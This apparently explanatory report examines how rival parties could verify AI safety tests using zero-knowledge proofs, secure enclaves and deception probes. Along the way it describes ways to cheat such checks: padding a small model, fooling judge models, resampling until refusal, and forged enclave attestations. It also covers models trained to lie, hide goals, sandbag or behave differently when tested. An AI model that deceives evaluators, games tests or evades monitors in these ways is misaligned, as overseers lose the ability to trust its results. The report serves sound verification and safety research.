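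Much of the speed comes from Maverick's design as a mixture of experts. Many of its layers contain 128 alternative sub-networks, called experts, and use only one of them for each token, alongside another that always runs (孙, 2026, *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*). Processing a token therefore uses only about 17 billion weights, and FlashProve proves only the computation that uses them. It also proves that the model used the right expert, without revealing which one. The developer produces the proof after sending the reply. This delay could hurt a customer who acts on a forged answer, but it hardly matters in a scheduled safety test.

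The system also saves work by proving requests in batches, which share the work of checking the weights against the commitment. Proving one request of 1,024 tokens takes about 58 seconds on a single Nvidia H100, a newer chip than the A100, while proving 24 requests together takes about 223 seconds. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and can then be used for about 16 million requests.

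At that rate, 3,000 requests would take a little under eight hours on one chip and cost less than $25, assuming a rental price of $3 an hour. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so the rival would finish sooner by checking 24 proofs at once. That would take about 45 minutes for all 3,000 if the checks didn't slow each other down. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, though on a small desktop machine. On that machine, 3,000 such proofs would have taken almost five years.

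In the main speed test, each proof confirmed only the first token of output, which would be enough for a multiple-choice question but not for a written answer. 孙 reports no measurable difference in proving time for a version that checked every token of the reply. FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, of request and reply combined. That rules out long conversations such as the patient chemist's, and models that write pages of reasoning before they answer.

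A rival would also have to trust the program that checks the proofs. Anthropic published the code, along with a second, slower checker written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The Lean proofs show that the slower checker accepts only what the soundness theorem covers, and the two checkers agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe exactly the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, adds that Claude helped build the system. A government that distrusts Anthropic would presumably write its own checker from the published specification.

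A rival couldn't check the soundness of a secret proof system. Attestable, a product for proving model outputs, launched in August with a reported speed of 53 tokens a second on a model with 31 billion weights. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that outsiders had no means of repeating the measurement at the time, and that the makers hadn't said which proof system they used. Without knowing the system, nobody could review its soundness.

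### Linking the test to the public product

FlashProve can attach a proof to any reply, so it could help a rival check whether the tested model is the one the public uses, which a commitment alone doesn't show. The rival could open an ordinary account, ask some questions and request proofs of the replies. If the proofs match the commitment from the safety test, the same weights produced the replies and the test results. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* regarded such a check as technically within reach and commercially useful, because an auditor could use it to learn whether earlier test results still apply. The check wouldn't cover models that the developer runs only for its own staff.

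The developer could also prove that it had tried something and failed. 孙 describes Anthropic's example of a developer proving that its model spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a piece of software and found none. A rival might ask for similar proof that the developer had tried hard to get weapons advice out of its model. The proof would confirm how much effort the developer made, but the rival would still have to read the attempts, or choose them itself, to know whether they were any good.

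Matching the proof to the live service is hard because the proof concerns a rounded copy of the model. FlashProve's tests took a public version of Maverick with weights already cut to four bits each and converted it to whole-number arithmetic. A commercial service would normally run a floating-point version. When two possible next words have almost equal scores, the two versions may choose differently. If they disagreed on one token in 200, an honest reply of 500 tokens would match the rounded model throughout only about 8 per cent of the time.

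The developer could avoid this by serving the rounded model to everyone. Otherwise the rules would have to tolerate some mismatches, and a dishonest developer could use that tolerance to change a few words. In a safety test run only for the rival, the developer can use the rounded model, but the rival then needs some reason to think the original model behaves the same way, especially on rare failures, where a small change in the scores might matter.

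### A small model in a large one's place

The proof also doesn't show that the model is as large as the developer says. Gong and colleagues demonstrate this with their Hollow-LLM attack. A dishonest provider declares a large architecture, fills most of it with weights that do nothing, hides a much smaller working model inside, and commits to the whole file. The proofs are valid because the file does produce those answers, but the provider can compute them with only the compute needed to run the small model.

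Each layer of a modern language model adds its result to its input, so a layer whose final weights are all zero passes its input through unchanged. A provider could add depth by stacking fifty such layers on a small model without altering a single answer. To add width, the provider can enlarge the tables so that only a small part carries the real signal. The verifier can't see the zeros because the proof hides the weights. Gong and colleagues stress that the proofs remain sound. Users had wrongly assumed that a valid proof also measures the amount of computing.

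Gong and colleagues consider a company that overcharges its customers, but a rival has reason to worry that a developer could pad out a small, well-behaved model and present it as its most advanced one. The rival would then receive 3,000 valid proofs of refusals from a model that the developer never intended to use for anything serious.

The rival can defend itself by adding some very difficult problems that a small model couldn't solve. This would set a minimum on the model's ability, which probably matters more to the rival than the number of weights. The proof does set a maximum on size, because the committed weights have to fit in the declared architecture. That might be useful in an agreement that limits model size.

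The systems described here make the architecture public. The rival learns how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how they connect, which a competing company may find valuable. An honest developer could adapt the hollow construction to hide some of this, by declaring a larger architecture than it uses and filling the spare parts with inactive weights. Each proof would then take more computation, and the rival would still learn which types of operation the model uses.

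### Scoring an answer the rival can't read

Someone or something has to decide whether a model's answer counts as help. The safety score in zkLLMPoT avoids this decision by measuring how likely the model is to produce a suitable refusal that the rival supplies along with a weapons request, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. If the refusal has six tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90 per cent, it would write that exact refusal only 53 per cent of the time. The score doesn't show whether the rest of its answers are refusals in other words or instructions for making a weapon. A model that begins with a refusal and then helps anyway could also score well.

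The developer has good reasons not to show the rival its model's written answers, so a second language model could judge them instead. This judge would read each hidden answer and label it as help or refusal, and the developer would prove the judge's calculation as well as its own model's. The judge's weights could be public. If the judge were as large as the model under test and read texts of similar length, the cost would roughly double, which looks affordable at FlashProve's prices.

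The rival would then depend on a judge that the developer may know how to fool. In zkLLMPoT, the two sides fix the scoring rule before the developer commits to the weights, so a developer that knows the judge can train its model to give harmful answers in a style the judge mistakes for refusals. Committing to the weights first would prevent this, and it appears mathematically possible because the commitment doesn't depend on how the test is scored. The rival should still test the judge on answers the rival has labelled itself, to see how often the judge makes mistakes.

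The developer can also cheat by exploiting randomness in the model's answers. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one try and help on the next. If the developer controls the random numbers, it can repeat each request until the model refuses and prove only that run. A model that helps half the time has a 99.9 per cent chance of refusing at least once in ten tries. The rival should therefore supply the random numbers after the developer has committed to the weights. Making the model always choose its most likely word also removes the problem, but then the test misses the less likely answers that users sometimes get.

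With these precautions, 3,000 proved refusals would support the same upper limit on the failure rate, about one in a thousand, as 3,000 refusals the rival had watched. They would be no more likely to reveal a hidden trigger.

### Tests that involve other software

Many of the most worrying behaviours appear only when a model acts as an agent, with a web browser, a file system or the ability to run programs. A proof can cover the model's side of such a test, for example by showing that the committed model decided to send a certain email after reading a certain web page. But the proof takes the page as an input and doesn't show where it came from. A developer could write a harmless page, give it to the model and claim that the model had found it online.

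In principle the developer could also prove the work of the other programs, but it would have to turn each of them into equations, and a live website runs on someone else's computer. Agent tests are also long, and a run of 200,000 tokens is about 200 times the length FlashProve accepts. Even if its speed stayed the same at that length, which is unlikely, proving 3,000 such runs would keep one chip busy for about nine weeks. For tests like these, the rival needs evidence about the whole computer that ran the test, including the browser, the files and the program that records the result.

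## Running an agreed test inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave can provide this evidence because it can run the whole test as ordinary software, including the developer's model, the rival's questions, the scoring program and even a web browser. Nobody has to turn any of it into equations. The chip then signs a record of the software it loaded, but both sides have to trust the chip.

### How an enclave works

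Chip makers developed enclaves largely for cloud computing, where customers process private data on someone else's machines. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chip keeps the machine's owner out. Each time an enclave starts, the chip generates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave writes to memory. The key stays in a part of the chip that no software can read, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. An administrator who looks at the memory should see only encrypted data.

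The owner could still run a different program from the one it promised, so the chip also keeps a record called a measurement. As the machine starts up, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control, beginning with the firmware and ending with the test program. Changing one line of the program changes its hash in the measurement.

The chip signs the measurement with a key that it derives from secret numbers fused into it at the factory. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. The signed measurement is called an attestation.

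A fingerprint is of little use to a rival that doesn't know which program it belongs to. The test program therefore needs public source code and a reproducible build, meaning that everyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file and so the same fingerprint. The measurement also has to cover the program's settings. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized such gaps in measurement when it audited WhatsApp's enclave system. In a safety test, an unmeasured setting could switch on an extra filter that the public product doesn't have.

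### A test with secrets on both sides

Suppose the rival wants to put its 3,000 weapons requests to the developer's model without revealing them. The test could go as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a test program. Each compiles it and notes the fingerprint.
2. One side starts an enclave that runs the program. The enclave generates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to it, and a private key that never leaves it.
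3. Each side sends the enclave a random number. The chip signs an attestation that contains the number, the measurement and the enclave's public key. The number shows that the attestation is new, and the key ties it to this particular enclave.
4. Each side checks the signature and compares the measurement with its own fingerprint. Only then does the developer release the key that decrypts its weights, and only then does the rival send its questions.
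5. The enclave checks the weights against the developer's commitment, runs the model on the questions and scores the answers.
6. The enclave sends out the agreed result with an attestation and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

The developer never reads the questions, so the rival can reuse them on the next model. With the zero-knowledge systems described above, the rival would have to write new ones. The side that starts the enclave can switch it off, so the rules must specify how to treat an unfinished test.

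The rival may want to hide its scoring program too, because a developer that knows how the program works can train a model to fool it. But then the developer would have to let a program it can't read access its weights. Trask and colleagues suggest that each side black out the sensitive parts of its code. A software tool then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This protects the weights from simple theft, though a hidden program might still leak information through the score.

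The developer can't use the tool to check whether the hidden test is fair, but the two sides could run the same test on a public model whose behaviour they both know. If a public model that reliably refuses weapons requests also fails, the developer has grounds to complain.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a working version of such a test, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The enclave had little memory and no graphics chip (GPU), which language models normally run on, so they reduced the model's weights to four bits each. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and the handling of toxic requests.

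The resulting certificate contains fingerprints of the weights, the test program and the test data, a measurement of the enclave's software, and one overall result. The enclave posts it to a public log. When a user later chats with the model, another enclave can issue a signed receipt that links the reply to the weights fingerprinted in the certificate. Much as with FlashProve's proofs, a rival with an ordinary account could use these receipts to check that the public product runs the tested model.

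For a second kind of certificate, the enclave takes in the full model, rounds its weights to four bits and signs the fingerprints of both versions. This shows that the smaller file came from the full model, but the two may still behave differently. The four-bit model got 51.4 per cent of the knowledge questions right, against 58.9 per cent for a version with 16-bit weights. Part of that gap arose because the two ran with different limits on text length. On the toxicity benchmark, the four-bit model gave toxic answers to 2.4 per cent of all prompts, against 2.6 per cent for the 16-bit version.

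The prototype wrote 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Each 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave itself therefore roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU accounted for the rest. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU matches the ordinary cores, and the enclave's own figures give about 48 times.)

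Schnabl and colleagues assume that the auditor and a regulator have agreed on the secret test, so the developer can rely on the regulator to reject an unfair one, but two rival states have no regulator with authority over both.

### Trials between organisations

Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried the procedure in 2024 with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for analysing data that its owner won't share. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal that used no secret material. The public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model, and the test data was five rows from a public biology dataset. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computation.

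A trial with real secrets followed in 2026. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. One tester was AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It used benchmark prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that the benchmark's makers had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the model's responses either.

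The trial showed that a company's security and legal staff will agree to such a test, but AVERI still had to trust Google on several points. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some of Google's code for running the model remained secret, because rewriting it with public components would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint. Google also owned the data centre. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves. A developer might allow a non-profit to do that, but probably not a rival.

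Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the trial is evidence about the procedure, not about Gemini's safety. The US government has remained interested in the method. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a research agreement between OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body.

### Speed and size

On GPUs that support enclaves, the slowdown is small. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a slowdown of 4 to 8 per cent on Nvidia's H100, which shrank as the chip handled more text at once. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports 1 to 7.5 per cent on newer chips for a model with 397 billion weights. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found 1 to 3 per cent on well-configured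 machines. Nvidia sells the chips and Asad and Grunseid work for an enclave company, so both have a commercial interest in low figures, but Chrapek and Copik's measurements, from ETH Zurich, are not much higher.

The slowdown is small because the GPU does its arithmetic at full speed and the encryption affects only what moves in and out. On the chips that Asad and Grunseid tested, every instruction from the main processor to the GPU took about 12 millionths of a second longer. In a small simulation that needed 181 instructions for each step of writing, sending them one at a time made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling them cut the loss to 4 per cent. Standard software without such adjustments lost 30 to 40 per cent, which would still be acceptable for an occasional safety test.

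Model size is a harder limit. DeepMind's announcement called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite "frontier class", but the model ran on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. When Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025, an enclave couldn't span several GPUs. By mid-2026 Asad and Grunseid could run one across eight B200s, which have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory in total. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) puts Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, at 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, leaving very little room for the model's working memory. Phala (2026), which sells enclave hosting, lists Kimi K3 among the models it serves in enclaves.

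A model that fills several terabytes needs more than one such machine. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between machines, but they expect it to be harder to protect efficiently. In January 2026 Nvidia announced a system that extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server* (2026), it was expected to reach customers in the second half of the year. The trials with Anthropic and Google each used a single type of GPU, the H100, and AI models far smaller than those a rival would worry about most. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a design for enclave tests that also examine a model's internals, judges the underlying enclave technology ready for production, but that judgement is easier to accept for a dispute between companies than for one between states.

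### When the opponent owns the machine

A hostile state that owns the machine can open it and bring in a laboratory. Researchers published three attacks in late 2025 that needed this kind of physical access:

| Attack | What it broke | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | The integrity of Intel and AMD enclaves on servers with an older type of memory | Under $50 |
| WireTap | The secrecy of Intel's older SGX enclaves, also on older memory | About $1,000 |
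| TEE.fail | Current Intel and AMD enclaves, and through them Nvidia's attestation for GPUs | Under $1,000 |

The Hacker News (2025) reports the costs of the Battering RAM and WireTap attacks, and SecurityWeek reports the cost of TEE.fail. TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for AI tests because it yields signing keys that let an attacker run a model outside any enclave and still present a valid attestation. The Gemini trial relied on Intel's current enclaves and on Nvidia's attestation.

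The chip makers consider physical attacks out of scope and did not promise fixes. AMD plans no countermeasure to TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). SecurityWeek reported that Intel responded to Battering RAM by recommending an extra encryption feature on some of its processors and urging customers to guard their machines. The researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the flaw.

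A developer that hosts the machine could use a stolen signing key to certify a perfect score for a test that never took place. It could also read the rival's questions and train its next model on them. If the rival hosts the machine instead, it could copy the weights.

The stolen key needn't come from the machine in the test. An attestation shows that the signing key belongs to some genuine chip, so a key from any chip of the right kind will work unless the two sides have agreed on particular chips beforehand. They could do this by recording each chip's public key when they install it.

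Some attacks don't require physical access to the hardware. Tom's Hardware reported a 2026 attack called Fabricked that let a malicious host read and alter protected memory on AMD's server chips and forge attestations, with a 100 per cent success rate. Gloria Z considers such flaws numerous but fixable, since years of public attacks tend to make a system stronger. But the commercial incentive to fix them is limited, because a company that rents out private chatbots gains little from making its enclaves safe against an intelligence agency.

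### Who holds the signing keys

Even if nobody can break the chip, the rival must still trust its maker. Gloria Z points out that whoever can certify signing keys can, in principle, produce a valid attestation for any software without owning a chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American companies, hold this power for the main server processors and AI chips.

Using several makers helps little if the same government can compel them all. When Apple moved part of its private AI service to Google's data centres, it combined protections from Nvidia, Intel and Google, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026). This arrangement helps an iPhone owner who worries about one dishonest supplier, but it would do little to reassure Beijing, because Washington can compel all three companies.

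A Chinese developer that wants to prove something to the United States faces a different problem. The United States might well trust an attestation from an American chip, as long as the Chinese host couldn't extract the chip's key. But the developer would have to load its weights into hardware that could contain a hidden way of leaking them. It might accept this if the machine were in China without a network connection, but the United States would then have to worry about physical attacks on the chip.

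### Defences against a hostile state

One defence is to seal the machine in an enclosure that shows when someone has opened it. This protects the score better than the weights, because inspectors who find a broken seal can throw out the result and repeat the test, but they can't retrieve weights that someone has already copied. When the rival hosts the machine, the developer would want an enclosure that erases the keys as soon as anyone tampers with it. The rival would then have to trust that enclosure and whoever designed it, too.

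The two sides could also run the same test on a chip from each country. A false score would have to get past both chips, so each side could rely on the one it trusts. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this puts the secrets in two places, and breaking either enclave would leak them. Suppose each type of chip has an independent 10 per cent chance of a secret flaw that allows both false scores and leaks. Using both chips instead of one cuts the chance that a false score could pass from 10 to 1 per cent, but raises the chance that the weights could leak from 10 to 19 per cent. A developer that cares more about protecting its weights than about convincing the rival would refuse.

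A jointly guarded site addresses physical access more directly, because neither side can tamper with the machine while the other is watching. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposed such a site for the sensitive part of a check. The two sides would still have to trust the chip maker, but they could reduce that need by picking the machine at random from ordinary commercial stock, keeping it off any network and destroying it after the test, so that there would be little chance of a hidden flaw leaking anything. With these precautions, the guards would provide most of the security and the enclave would be a backup. The developer would also have to allow a copy of its weights into a building that its rival helps to run.

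In the longer term, open hardware designs could make the chips themselves easier to trust. Gloria Z lists several projects, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, that publish designs for the security components of chips, and some of these designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Engineers from both countries can check a published design for flaws, but it doesn't show whether the factory followed it or who had access to the signing key when the factory put it in. Gloria Z suggests using a component that derives the key from tiny random differences between chips, so that nobody has to insert one. The two sides could then record the public keys together. Bringing all this to the large AI chips that a frontier model needs would probably take years.

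None of these defences fully replaces the others. For two hostile states today, a guarded site with agreed machines looks the most practical, since it relies on people and buildings that each side can check for itself. A competing company that can't get near the machine could reasonably accept an enclave in a neutral cloud if it trusts the cloud's staff and the chip maker.

### Enclaves compared with zero-knowledge proofs

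| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 70 to 95 times that of a normal run, for FlashProve | Usually 1 to 8 per cent more than a normal run |
| Length of each test | Up to 1,024 tokens, for FlashProve | Whatever the model can handle |
| What the check covers | The model's calculation, in rounded arithmetic | All the measured software on the machine |
| Rival's questions | The developer reads them | Secret, if the enclave holds |
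| Location of the weights | The developer's own computers | Wherever the two sides put the machine |
| What the rival has to trust | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof | The chip makers, the measured software and whoever can reach the machine |

The enclave's wider scope matters most for agent tests. It can hold the model, a browser, a file system and saved copies of web pages, and run them for hundreds of thousands of tokens at close to normal speed. The test would have to use saved pages because the developer could tamper with a live website outside the enclave. An enclave can also run the developer's usual floating-point model, so the two sides don't have to settle whether a rounded copy behaves the same way.

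A zero-knowledge proof is safer for the developer than an enclave because the weights never leave the developer's own computers. It is also safer for the rival in one respect, since opening up the developer's server doesn't help anyone forge a proof. Neither method improves the test, so a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test would pass under either.

The two methods could also support each other. Suppose a developer with a stolen signing key reports that its model refused all 3,000 questions when it gave harmful answers to 30. After the test, the rival could pick 300 of its questions at random, reveal them, and ask for zero-knowledge proofs that the committed model's answers deserve the reported scores. This sample would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one harmful answer. At FlashProve's speed, the proofs would take an hour or two on one chip,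 even if they also covered a judge as large as the model.

The enclave would have to run the rounded model with fixed random numbers for the answers to match. The rival would use up 300 questions on each spot check, and the check works only for answers short enough to prove. For long agent tests, the rival would still depend on the enclave and its guards.

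## Certifying interpretability findings

An interpretability finding is a claim about what happens inside a model while it produces an answer. Suppose the developer's model has refused all 3,000 weapons requests. After each refusal, the test program asks "Would you have refused this outside a test?" and the model answers "Yes". Nothing in the text shows whether that is true. The developer might therefore report, as further evidence, that a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, found no sign of deception in the 3,000 conversations.

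### How a probe works

As a model processes a text, each layer produces several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) writes this as *P* = σ(*wᵀh* + *b*), where *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of coefficients, *b* the constant, and σ a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, if there were only two activations, 0.5 and −1, with coefficients 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, the total would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the probe would give a 73 per cent probability of deception.

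An algorithm finds the coefficients from labelled examples. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 such examples, which they believe is the largest collection of its kind. In a typical example, an assistant gives a true or false answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". Anyone who reads the conversation can tell whether the reply is false. Their best probes are small neural networks that take input from six layers and many tokens at once. In most tests, the researchers compare a probe's score after "Yes" with its score after "No" to the same question, which removes any effect of the subject matter.

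The tester picks a score threshold for raising an alarm, set so that only a small share of honest conversations cross it, such as 1 per cent. The detection rate is the share of lies that cross it. Many papers instead report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 50 per cent. A probe can have a high AUROC but a low detection rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for detecting when AI agents had falsified something under pressure. The probe read the activations of a small open model as that model processed transcripts from Google's Gemini. Its AUROC was 97.9 per cent, but it missed most of the falsifications at a strict threshold.

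Mistakes in setting the threshold can also make a probe look better than it is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that their probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reran it in *Did you lie?*, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2 per cent.

| What the model did | Lies caught | False alarms |
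|---|---|---|
| Lied in response to a prompt (Cooney and colleagues, correcting the 2025 result) | 73.2% | 1% |
| Falsified something as an agent (*AgentDecept*) | 56.8% | 2% of neutral turns |
| The same, with a stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% of neutral turns |
| Denied a hidden goal to a business customer (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | 94% | 2% |
| Denied the same goal to a free user | 2% | 2% |

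With a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, an honest model would set off about 60 alarms in 3,000 conversations, so "no sign of deception" can only mean about that many alarms. If the probe catches 94 per cent of lies, a model that lied every time would set off about 2,820, and the rival would easily notice. A model that lied three times would add only about three alarms to the 60, and the rival would probably not notice. The probe is much better at revealing frequent lying than occasional lies. At the detection rate in the last row, even a model that lied every time would set off only 60 alarms, about as many as an honest model.

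### What the certificate covers

An enclave can certify how many alarms an agreed probe raised when run on the committed model during these conversations. A zero-knowledge proof could do so too. It already covers the calculation that produces the activations, and a simple probe would add only a few thousand multiplications per token. The probe would have to be fitted to the rounded model that the proof uses.

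Neither method can certify, in the same way, that the probe measures deception. To accept that it does, the rival has to believe that the labels on the probe's training examples were right, that the probe still works on conversations unlike those examples, and that the model's training hasn't made its readings unreliable.

### Whether the labels are right

A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues point out that it may have come to believe the claim, or may produce the words as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding, so a probe's results on such models are hard to interpret, whether good or bad. The problem is partly circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something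 is itself a form of lie detection.

The best reply is to build test cases where the model's belief shows up somewhere other than in its answer. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that write their hidden belief in their reasoning and then deny it. One model writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses feminine endings when it translates her sentence into French, but when she asks, it replies that it has no information about her gender. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models each multiple-choice question ten times without pressure, kept the questions that got the same answer every time, and then used a hint to push the model towards a different answer. On most of the models tested, the probe almost perfectly identified the answers that contradicted the model's belief.

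These labels identify only statements that the model believes are false. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't try to detect deceptive intent or true but misleading statements. Their probes also depend on what the model knows about itself. On one model trained to underperform in mathematics, the probe's AUROC for denials was only 63 per cent, but it rose to 93 per cent once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They take this as evidence that the model hadn't necessarily believed it was underperforming. Similarly, a model that refuses weapons requests only in tests may have no belief about what it does elsewhere. Its "Yes" would then be wrong without being a lie, and even a perfect probe wouldn't flag it.

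### Whether the probe works in new situations

Different kinds of deception may look different inside a model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the best single probe for all kinds raised the AUROC by only 3.2 percentage points over a baseline, while matching a probe to each kind raised it by 10.8. Detectors have even more trouble going from lies that a prompt requests to lies that training instils. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors based on activations or word probabilities. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, on which guessing scores 50 per cent. The detectors scored 81 to 85 per cent on prompted lies but only 50 to 65 per cent on models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs.

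Training probes on more varied data has since resolved part of this objection. In October, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of the same models trained to lie and one of their own, and reached AUROCs between 90.4 and 99.7 per cent on five of the eight. In tests of agents secretly pursuing a task the user hadn't asked for, the probes kept improving as the number of examples grew to 153,000. Their AUROC reached 98.7 per cent, slightly above the 97.7 per cent of the best language model that read the agent's actions, and they cost far less to run.

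A model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to lie also shows how a probe can fail. They trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free users it behaved normally. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, described the type of user. The probe caught 94 per cent of the denials when the prompt described a business customer, but only 2 per cent when it described a free user. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model has a separate persona for free users, which in a sense "believes" that it has no hidden goal.

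An inspection could bring out a well-behaved persona, so a negative probe result would reveal little about the persona that serves customers. The rival can reduce this risk by using the system prompts of real products and choosing a probe for the specific danger it fears, but it can't try every context.

### Whether training has spoiled the reading

Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, can accidentally disrupt a probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a result by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average AUROC on unfamiliar tasks across four models fell to 37.6 per cent after training that did not target the probe. A value below 50 per cent means the probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A dishonest developer could disrupt the probe deliberately by rewarding its model for not triggering it.

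The paper's experiments suggest that the information was still in the activations and the probes were detecting the wrong thing. If a probe is trained only on honest answers, the true answer is always the one the model is about to give, so the probe can't learn to tell the two apart. A probe trained this way scored near zero on a model that reinforcement learning had taught to answer falsely. Probes trained on a mix of honest and deceptive examples reached an AUROC of 100 per cent at the model's last layer. The rival should therefore insist on a mixed set of examples and refit the probe to the finished model.

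The rival can guard against deliberate tampering by keeping its probe secret, as with its test questions, until the developer has committed to the weights. The developer might still have trained the model against many similar probes. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders also examine intermediate versions of the model, the reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. Complete records of these would show whether the developer had used a probe as a training target.

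### The case for access to a model's internals

All these replies require some access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely get. In a 2024 paper, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, which lets testers see only a model's inputs and outputs, isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Developers worry that more access would expose their secrets. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a summary of that paper, suggests that evaluators could run programs on a model's internals without being able to copy them, or could work in a secure room.

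The case has become stronger as models have learned to recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, whose written reasoning mentioned being tested 0.8 per cent of the time, while its activations showed unspoken signs of test awareness 6.5 per cent of the time. It also reports that the rate of covert misbehaviour by OpenAI's o3 rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when researchers deleted the model's written thoughts about being tested.

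Apollo Research also wants evaluators to be able to steer models, which means changing the activations during a run to strengthen or weaken an internal pattern. Anthropic weakened patterns related to test awareness in two of its models and found that some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Steering could help a rival whose tests the model can easily recognise. The rival would need to compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size, since any disturbance might alter the model's behaviour.

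Apollo Research's business is testing models, so it benefits from wider access, but academic opinion has also shifted toward it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows closer scrutiny, and adds that the secure facilities in use lag behind what is possible. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluations still rely on black-box access.

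It is less clear how much access a rival needs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained lie detectors on four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Access to the layer nearest the output helped a great deal, and access to earlier layers added little. More access didn't always help the detectors with kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on.

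Some useful signals don't require activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probabilities that eight models trained to lie gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median AUROC of 91.3 per cent, against 90.8 per cent for the probe. In Cooney and colleagues' tests on models trained to lie, the best detector was a language model that read the written reasoning. It scored 82 per cent, though partly because the researchers had picked models whose reasoning revealed the lie. A developer that refuses to expose every layer could therefore still offer the reasoning, the word probabilities and one layer of activations.

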